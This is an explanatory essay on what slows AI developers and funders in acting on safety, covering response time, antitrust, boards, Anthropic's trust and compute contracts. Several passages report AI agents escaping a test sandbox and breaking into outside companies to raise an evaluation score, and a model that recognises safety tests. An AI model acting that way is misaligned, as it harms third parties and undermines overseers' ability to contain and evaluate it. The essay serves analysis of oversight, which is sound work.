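# What limits how quickly AI developers and research funders can act on safety

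## What it means to act quickly on safety

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their makers did not intend. How fast that effort responds to a new danger depends largely on two kinds of organisation, frontier developers and funders. Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Funders are the foundations, donors and public agencies that pay others to do safety research or policy work. They include Coefficient Giving, a private grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models and also gives grants to outside researchers.

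In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both help set the pace at their own companies, so it is not obvious why they would need the government's help to change it. The reason depends on how long each possible measure takes to work and what kind of limit it faces.

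### Safety measures and the stages of building a model

A safety measure is any costly change that an organisation makes to reduce risk. A developer can delay a training run, keep a finished model unreleased or restrict it to vetted customers, improve its computer security, or move engineers from products to safety. It can also let in an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access close to that of an employee. Funders can give more money to an existing team, pay for researchers' computing time, train newcomers to the field, or start a new research group. They cannot withhold a model, but they affect developers indirectly through the knowledge, tests and people they pay for.

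Which measure is suitable depends on a model's stage of development. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages, which overlap in practice. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, largely through reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not, based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. They alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specifications. The company's own staff may then use the model internally, sometimes to help build its successor, and the company may release it to customers or the public.

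Some measures are available only at one stage. Bengio and colleagues report that removing material about biological weapons from the training data can keep a model from acquiring that knowledge, but a developer has to do the filtering before the model learns from the data. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse but doesn't limit internal use. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a frontier developer, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from public deployment, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

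That would not have prevented the best-known incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to score higher on an internal evaluation, and the harm did not depend on customers using them. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei has since proposed a measure aimed at internal use, in which Congress would bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train future ones.

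### The four parts of response time

Response time is the time from a warning sign to a working safety measure. It has four parts: noticing the sign, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision, and waiting for the measure to take effect. Economists divide the delays in monetary policy in much the same way. A central bank needs time to recognise a shock and choose a response, and the economy then takes months more to react.

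A developer can be slow to notice a safety problem even when the evidence is on its own computers. Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests (Fortune, 2026). A developer can also miss a problem entirely. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra, an OpenAI model, could tell about half the time that it was in a safety test. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, so a real warning sign may never reach the people who would act on it.

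Deciding takes until the people whose consent matters have agreed. A developer can do part of this in advance by publishing a safety framework, which links levels of model capability to required safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Carrying out a decision means rewriting software, hiring and signing contracts. Taking effect is the easiest part to forget, because the organisation has already done what it promised. A decision to withhold a model works at once, but a research grant begins to reduce risk only when the research produces something and a developer adopts it.

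The basic test compares response time with the time available, which is the time left before the risk that a measure addresses becomes serious. Counting both from the same warning sign, a measure can help only if

noticing + deciding + carrying out + taking effect < time available.

A measure that fails the test comes too late for the risk in question, however good it is, and one that passes may still not work. The time available is itself an uncertain forecast. For example, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

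Two hypothetical cases show how the sum works. In the first, a developer is testing an AI agent when it tries to escape its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain it. The developer plans to start using a more capable successor 16 weeks later and wants a stronger sandbox by then. In the second, researchers publish evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. A foundation wants a method for detecting this and guesses that developers will need one within 18 months. It can start a new research group or expand an existing team.

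| | Developer rebuilds its sandbox (weeks) | Funder founds a new group (months) | Funder expands an existing team (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Deciding | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Carrying out | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Taking effect | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| **Response time** | **13** | **24** | **15** |
| **Time available** | **16** | **18** | **18** |

The developer finishes with three weeks to spare. But suppose the successor is ready sooner than planned, after 10 weeks. Deciding instantly would save one week, but the response would still take 12. Most of that time goes to rebuilding, so the company has to speed up the rebuilding or delay the successor. A four-week delay would give it 14 weeks, enough for the original 13-week plan.

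The foundation's new group arrives six months late. Approving the grant in two months instead of four would only reduce the total to 22 months. Expanding the existing team would produce results three months early, but it may achieve less, because the team has its own habits and interests and a new group might have found a better method. Short deadlines push a funder towards people who are already at work, even if it would have chosen others with more time.

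Delaying new capabilities differs from most safety measures because it gives developers more time for all the others. This is the core of Amodei's argument for pacing. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety research.

### Prohibitions, prices and shortages

When an organisation fails to act in time, it is usually because a law or contract forbids the action, the action is expensive, or nobody is free to do the work.

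Developers mention antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, more than any other prohibition. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination useful for pacing are "legally challenging" and will need government support, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes that he suggested limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety. Funders face restrictions too. For example, a foundation that accepts a gift for cancer research is not allowed to spend it on AI, however urgent the need.

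More often, an organization can act quickly if it accepts a loss. Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote that its pause in training and evaluation in September 2026 had come "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders cannot check how much it lost, but the company did pause, so the loss was one it could accept. For a funder, acting quickly usually means making more mistakes. It can approve grants after a lighter review if it accepts that more of them will fail.

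Money does not quickly fix a shortage of skilled people. A developer may have ample cash but only a handful of engineers who understand its sandbox well enough to rebuild it. A foundation may have a large endowment but only four people who can tell a promising proposal from a weak one. Both can hire, but recruits take months to find and more months to become useful.

Different kinds of limits need very different remedies. Only a legislature, a court or the other party to a contract can lift a prohibition. The financial cost of acting falls if somebody compensates the company, or if its rivals have to bear the same cost. Hiring and training can relieve a shortage of skilled staff, and ideally they begin before the emergency. These categories overlap somewhat. A cost high enough to bankrupt a company works much like a prohibition, and leaders under pressure have some reason to describe ordinary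 costs as that high.

### "We cannot pause"

A chief executive might say "we cannot pause". Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* in a remark quoted by The Next Web: "It is their company. They could just stop." Whether he is right depends partly on whom the chief executive means by "we".

If "we" means one company, he has a good case. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, so no prohibition prevented them from delaying by a few weeks. Stopping a training run also takes few people. The remaining obstacle is that a company may lose a lot of ground to its competitors. Amodei called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks very substantial, because he says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Shortages matter once a pause has begun, since a pause is worth little unless somebody can use it.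 Similarly, Amodei says that calls to slow down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

Sinofsky's answer is too simple if "we" means the whole industry. No chief executive can stop a rival's training run, and an agreement among rivals to stop together might need the antitrust exemptions that Amodei has suggested. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do.

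"We cannot pause" can also mean that a company could pause but that doing so would not help. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company would change who leads the race without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. In terms of response time, the pause would fail at the last step, because it would never take effect. That may be true of a long unilateral halt, but it is much less convincing for a short delay that a company uses to repair its own sandbox, since the repair makes its models safer whatever its rivals do.

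One sentence can combine several of these meanings. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, the benefits the world would forgo, and his belief that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so he must think Anthropic can stop. "Infeasible" presumably describes a halt across the whole field, and "undesirable" is a judgement that others can dispute.

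### Inability and unwillingness

An organisation is unable to take a measure if no decision its leaders could make would bring it about in time. It is unwilling if its leaders could make such a decision but decline to. Prohibitions and shortages tend to make organisations unable to act. A leader who rejects a feasible measure because of its drawbacks is unwilling, though not necessarily wrong, since the drawbacks may outweigh the benefits. Willingness can also be conditional. OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez paraphrases this clause as a warning that the company may cut corners if someone else does.

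From outside, a developer or funder that cannot act faster looks the same as one that could but would have to give up too much. In both cases the training run goes ahead or the grant does not arrive, and the evidence that would distinguish them is mostly private. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers know which safety problems arose during training and how their models did on internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves, in part to protect legitimate trade secrets. Outsiders know least about the models that companies use only internally. To check a company's claim that it lacks the staff to act faster, they would need to know what its security engineers are working on this month. To check a claim that acting faster would lose too much ground to rivals, they would need to know how close those rivals are, which the company itself can only estimate. OpenAI complains that it makes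 consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers operate to comparable standards.

Doubts about developers' motives add to the difficulty. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) sets Amodei's call for a slower pace beside Anthropic's commercial position at the time. Anthropic was, in Karpf's view, ahead in the race, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows everyone can benefit the company in front. Critics bring the same charge of self-interest against most safety letters from large developers, though The Next Web describes it as a charge, not a proven motive. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Neither argument settles much, because a company can benefit from a policy and still be sincere and right about it, and a chief executive's account of his own company's sacrifices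 is not independent evidence.

An organization's actions are a better guide than its statements, within limits. A company that pauses for several weeks has shown that it can pause for that long, but not that it could survive a year's pause. Embedded evaluators could help, since a person with an employee's access can see whether a run has really stopped and whether engineers have moved to safety work, though not why the leadership chose as it did. People who apply to funders rarely have even that much access. An applicant who has heard nothing for five months cannot tell whether the foundation doubts the proposal or has nobody free to read it.

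## Who has the authority to slow a developer down

The law gives boards a great deal of room to give up revenue for the sake of safety, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken a legal form that gives them more. One explanation for developers' haste is that directors' duties to shareholders make such a choice illegal, so that goodwill inside the company could not slow development. That explanation is mostly wrong, because the duties leave boards more discretion than it assumes.

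### What directors owe shareholders

The argument has four premises:

1. Directors have a legal duty to shareholders.
2. The duty is to make shareholders as much money as possible.
3. Slowing down makes less money than going fast.
4. Courts will enforce the duty against directors who slow down anyway.

Delaware, the legal home of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, requires directors to act with care and loyalty towards the company and its shareholders. In an ordinary company, this duty is broadly financial. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, because its controlling owners had adopted it to protect the site's public-service culture rather than the value of the shares. But Delaware law sets no deadline for financial returns, so directors can give up revenue this year for what they believe will be a stronger company ten years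 from now.

A developer can only predict whether slowing down will lose it money. Rivals may take customers from a company that waits, but safety failures are expensive too. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

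Shareholders would struggle to stop a board from slowing down by suing it. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. A shareholder who sues has to overcome that presumption, for example by proving that a director had a conflict of interest. Otherwise, the judge will uphold any decision that had a rational business purpose, without asking whether it was wise. A board that delays a model for three months after reading worrying test results is therefore about as safe from a lawsuit as a board can be, but it would be less safe if it closed the company for humanity's sake and admitted that shareholders got nothing in return.

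Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations covers much of that remaining gap. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October to sell shares to the public, lists what its directors must balance as shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Directors satisfy it if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that every person of sound judgement would reject. This standard protects directors equally whether they choose to pause or to race.

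The statute also limits who can sue over the balance. Plaintiffs must be shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Users, neighbours and the general public cannot sue under it, even though the purpose is for their benefit. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* gave Anthropic's valuation as $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, 2 per cent would be $30 billion of stock, while $2 million would be about one share in 750,000. If Anthropic is listed, almost any fund could therefore sue it for going too slowly or too fast, but would face the same deference to directors.

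NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic has also warned investors in its filing that it may delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of the company's legal form. A lower stock price would be a cost of having the freedom to slow down, and the company can choose to accept it.

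The law mostly lets a developer's directors decide whether to slow down, so authority over the developer depends on who chooses the directors, who can remove them, and whether others follow their decisions.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The decision needed only a majority of the board and took effect the same day, but it did not last. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a commercial subsidiary. Its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, a design that Altman had helped to create, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

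The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and the supplier of the cloud computing it used to train its models, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Many of them owned equity in OpenAI, which was worth over $80 billion and would have lost most of that value if they had all left. Venture capitalists also pressed for Altman's return. The board gave in, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

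The directors had the legal right to make the decision and made it quickly, but they could not carry it out. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it can't stop engineers from leaving, and it can't replace a supplier of tens of thousands of chips over a weekend. A mining company would have kept most of its assets even if its staff had left.

This is only partial evidence about what would happen if a board tried to slow development. The directors had removed a person rather than halted a training run, and they gave the staff very little explanation. Employees who revolt against a poorly explained dismissal might accept a pause if they could read the test results behind it. Many might welcome one, judging by the number who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. Before using its authority, a board would still be wise to find out how its staff and cloud provider would respond.

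### OpenAI after the reorganisation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft held about 27 per cent. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, had investigated the plan and allowed it with conditions.

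The most important condition requires the company's directors to consider only its mission on matters of safety and security, and bars them from weighing shareholders' financial interests. That is stricter than the Delaware statute, which requires directors to balance the two. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards and halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own safety framework would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

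On paper, OpenAI has a committee that can stop a release without asking the chief executive. But when the reorganisation took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who served only on its own board. The committee's clearest power is over releases, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved agents that OpenAI was testing internally. To prevent a similar incident, the committee would have to rely on its more general power to require safeguards. OpenAI's management announced the 2026 pauses itself, so they reveal little about whether the committee could stop a model that management wanted to release.

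The conditions may not last either. Fried, a critic of the arrangement quoted in Fortune (2026), would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general for changes because its structure was making it harder to sell shares at a good price. The pressures of 2023 also remain. Employees and investors still own stock whose value depends on the company's growth, and Microsoft now has a formal stake slightly larger than the foundation's.

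### Anthropic's trust and its founders

During the week of Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. According to TIME, he told them it could not. Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026, with five classes of stock that divide control between a trust and the company's founders.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
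|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

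The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, it had four trustees in October: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees are entitled to advance notice of certain major board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They do not run the company or set its strategy, and they cannot dismiss the chief executive.

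If the trustees wanted to stop a training run that Dario Amodei wanted to continue, they would have to work through the board. They could try to persuade the directors they had already chosen. If that failed, they would have to find replacements, elect them, and hope that the new directors would overrule or dismiss Amodei. The staff would then have to carry out the decision. This could take months, and the training run might be over by then.

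An empty board seat can affect who has the authority to slow a developer down. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong contributor loops (2026) described the company's board shortly before the listing. The trust had the right to fill four of seven seats but had left one empty, so its appointees were three of the six sitting directors. If the directors split evenly, the chief executive broke the tie. Anthropic had announced in April that the trust's appointees were a majority, as the business ethicist Kingston recorded, but by October they no longer were.

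Critics have long suspected that others could overrule the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently change or abolish it on terms that Anthropic had not published. In June 2026 Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. According to loops, the company's charter before the listing contained no such power, so it presumably lay in the trust's own unpublished agreement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the full filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

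Anthropic's trustees are supposed to restrain the people running the company, but the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* calls it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety and tried to use their board majority. The founders need their employees' support, which is some protection against a founder who has become reckless. But OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same.

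Anthropic's seven founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1 per cent of the votes, so any four of them can decide it. If they cannot agree, their share generally follows the split among Class A voters. Each founder also has about 1.6 per cent of the votes through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together they would have about 61 per cent, though Amodei alone is far from having control.

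The founders' special share lapses after most of them have left. Accounts of the preliminary filing disagree about when. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the final prospectus provides for a 450-day transition that begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a total of about 18 months. After that, the trust would still choose most of the board. Mowshowitz thinks the trust would effectively run Anthropic, and he worries that its members seem well suited to corporate governance but not especially to AI safety.

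The structure better protects founders who want to slow down. Public shareholders could not forbid a pause, because they could not outvote the founders or replace the board, and the trustees would have little reason to object. Contracts for computing power would still limit what the company could afford. Mowshowitz nevertheless reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't pace itself without the rest of the industry. If he is right, Anthropic could slow down alone but is unwilling to.

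### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

The other large American developers have simpler arrangements. They issue some shares with extra votes, mostly to founders, who can then sell much of their stake and keep control. This is common. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41 per cent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

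At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controlling shareholder, with about 60 per cent of the votes according to the investor service Webull. Meta's directors can advise or refuse him, but he can replace them. Elon Musk has a similar position at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. SpaceX is a Texas company, and Texas has written its own version of the business judgment rule into law, so SpaceX's directors are no more legally obliged to hurry than directors of a Delaware company.

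Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have together held slightly more than half of the shareholder votes in recent years, but neither runs the company. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can slow DeepMind down without asking them. If he refused, someone would have to persuade Page and Brin, or the board, which they can replace.

None of these companies has an equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Their controllers could slow AI work immediately, but if a controller wants to continue, no director or ordinary shareholder can overrule him for long.

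### "Who can say no?"

Share classes determine who elects a developer's directors, but not who can stop a training run at any hour. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that developers publish who has that power. They argue that people lose control of AI more because organisations delegate one decision after another, until nobody is in a position to refuse, than because machines seize control. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop or reverse the work while that still makes a difference. Those people must also have something to lose if they fail to act.

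Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every developer three questions. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check the results? An acceptable answer must include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stopping mechanism that somebody has used or tested. A company can also admit that it has never used or tested one, which Rosenbacke and colleagues would prefer to another description of a process.

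The most relevant disclosure in the proposal is a "governance map", which would name who can stop a developer from starting a training run above a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. It would also state who can override each of these people and which body must be told when that happens. A company could publish a map even if its competitors did not, and without losing much competitive advantage, because the map would reveal nothing about its models and would not commit it to slowing down. The proposal later goes much further and calls for outside supervisors with the power to stop work. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would not have that power.

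OpenAI could already fill in part of such a map. Kolter chairs a committee that can halt a release, and the agreement with the attorneys general dates from October 2025. OpenAI would still have to report how often the committee has intervened and whether anyone has tested its power to stop a model. Anthropic could state whether its trustees have ever asked the board to delay a model.

A map of who has authority would not have helped OpenAI's board in 2023. It would have shown that the directors could dismiss the chief executive, but when they did, he was back within a week. Testing an order to stop work partly addresses this problem, since a drill can reveal that an engineer lacks the right password or that a manager ignores the order. But no drill can reproduce 700 employees threatening to resign, as they did at OpenAI. A map also doesn't help people who don't know there is a problem. OpenAI's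 engineers saw some of its agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026, but the company understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a published map would show outsiders where to apply pressure, and that no theory they cite proves their measures would work. Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. Still, publishing a few names and the results of a drill takes little effort, and a company that refused would need to explain why.

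### Does concentrated control make a developer faster?

A controlling founder can decide in an afternoon what a board might discuss for a month. That speed matters in an emergency, but deciding is often a small part of response time. In the hypothetical sandbox repair, the decision took one week out of thirteen. Concentrated control has a larger effect on whether a company decides to stop at all than on how quickly it responds.

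Suppose seven people each judge a warning independently. Each has a 60 per cent chance of favouring a halt if the warning is serious, 30 per cent if it is ambiguous, and 10 per cent if it is a false alarm. The table gives the chance that the company halts under three rules.

| Who can order a halt | Serious warning | Ambiguous warning | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | 60% | 30% | 10% |
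| Any four of the seven | 71% | 13% | 0.3% |
| Any one of the seven | 99.8% | 92% | 52% |

Majority rule does better than a single controller when the danger is clear, and it almost never halts work over a false alarm. It does worse when the evidence is ambiguous, as early evidence of a new danger usually is. Letting any one person order a halt catches nearly every real danger but stops work for about half of the false alarms. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where a single "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. This rule makes sense for a halt that is easy to undo, such as switching off an agent overnight, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to abandon a model that took a year to build.

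The calculation makes groups whose members think alike look better than they are. All seven of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company and own nearly equal stakes in it, and some of them met more than a decade ago. Their votes are unlikely to be independent, so on many questions the seven may act more like a single controller. Outsiders on the board would bring different views only if they knew enough about AI to trust their own judgement over the founders'.

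When one person controls a company, its safety policy also depends on his opinions, health and other interests. Zuckerberg could pause Meta's AI work even if every other shareholder objected. The same voting control protected him during the years when shareholders warned him about children's safety and Meta kept pushing back.

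## Money committed in advance

Developers reserve computing power years ahead, under contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. These contracts do little to prevent a pause of a few weeks, because the developer owes the same money whether it pauses or not. They matter more over several years, since a developer whose revenue stopped growing might eventually be unable to pay.

### Sunk costs, commitments and opportunity costs

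A sunk cost is money that a company has spent and cannot recover. If a developer spends $500 million training a model and then finds that the model deceives its testers, the $500 million is gone whether or not the company releases the model. A noncancelable commitment is a payment that a company has not yet made but owes under contract, even if it never uses what it ordered. An opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a company gives up. If a developer could have sold a new model for six weeks but held it back, its opportunity cost includes the profit it would have made in that time.

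Only the opportunity cost is a direct reason not to slow down. The cost of a pause is the difference between a company's position if it pauses and its position if it carries on. Sunk costs and noncancelable commitments are the same either way, so they aren't part of that cost. Managers often find this hard to accept, because an idle data centre looks like waste and they remember what they paid for it.

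Commitments can still limit a developer indirectly. It has to pay its bills out of revenue, savings or new investment, and a slowdown long enough to reduce all three could bankrupt it. Before signing a commitment, a developer that thinks it may want to slow down in 2028 can order less capacity or pay more for a contract that it can leave.

### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic's prospectus gives the most detailed public account of a developer's commitments. Its largest contract with a single cloud company at the time of the first public filing was with Google, but its contract with Amazon is the simplest example. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services between May 2026 and April 2036. Mint's *Explained* describes a "true-up" clause that requires Anthropic to pay Amazon the difference if its spending falls short of the minimum. If Anthropic spent only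 $90 billion over the ten years, it would still owe the other $20 billion.

The contracts with SpaceX's AI unit are more flexible. Anthropic may pay up to $120.5 billion by 2029 (Infobae, *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo*, 2026). Payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Neither side can cancel during initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, either can leave with 90 days' notice, so the earliest exits would come around late April and late June.

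The table lists the main contracts as summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It also includes the increases of 10 November that TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reported.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five years from delivery | After a default |
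| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and does not repair it |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | With 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach and does not repair it |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
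| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | After a serious breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | At once for $34.9 billion of it, because Lambda missed a deadline |

Press totals for these commitments range from about $500 billion to $900 billion, mainly because journalists counted different things. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carried Reuters' figure in September, which came from an early confidential prospectus and covered six partners. It included $84.5 billion for SpaceX, the most Anthropic might pay it at the time, and an estimated $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. Reuters said about 80 per cent of the total was noncancelable or payable regardless of use, which matches the share owed to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, Fortune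 reached $542 billion to $567 billion by combining $417 billion of agreements with capacity Anthropic had reserved for 2028 to 2031. Tom's Hardware reached $782 billion to $807 billion by adding up every contract named in the October filing, including that reserved capacity.

Anthropic left the total for its own commitments blank in October, then reported $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion eight days later. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that the $895.4 billion total excluded $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments with no fixed price. It included $213.8 billion under agreements that someone could already terminate or that depended on conditions such as a supplier finding finance. Subtracting that leaves about $680 billion of firmer commitments, which is probably the best single figure for what Anthropic cannot easily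 get out of.

The commitments are least flexible in the near term. Of the $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, only $4.3 billion fell under agreements with such conditions or termination rights. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of the chips it had during its training delay were ordered in 2025. Amazon has also offered up to $15 billion of financing in instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching set levels of computing capacity, so Anthropic could lose some of that money if it expands more slowly.

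Amodei's calls for a slower pace are in tension with these contracts. The monthly fee was $1.25 billion according to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quoted in May, and it had grown to about $3.1 billion by October. A company can buy more computing power and still train new models more slowly, for example by using the extra chips to serve customers. But each new contract raises the revenue the company will need later, which makes a long slowdown harder to afford.

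### Can Anthropic afford to slow down?

Until recently Anthropic spent more on computing than it earned in revenue. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) gives its 2025 revenue as about $4.6 billion, against $7.33 billion spent on computing. In the first half of 2026 revenue rose to $16.3 billion and computing cost $8.95 billion. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.96 billion. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of it to an accounting charge, caused by the rising value of securities that investors could convert into shares. The operating loss was $693 million.

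Mowshowitz put the company's cash at $131 billion in October. Its November stock market listing raised about $81 billion more, though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders, who were also selling shares.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the later filing put payments due in the year after September 2026 at $70.7 billion. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total about $68 billion. If revenue stopped growing, these contracts would therefore take all of it, leaving nothing for salaries. Anthropic's savings could cover the gap for a year or more, and a six-week delay would not come close to making it insolvent.

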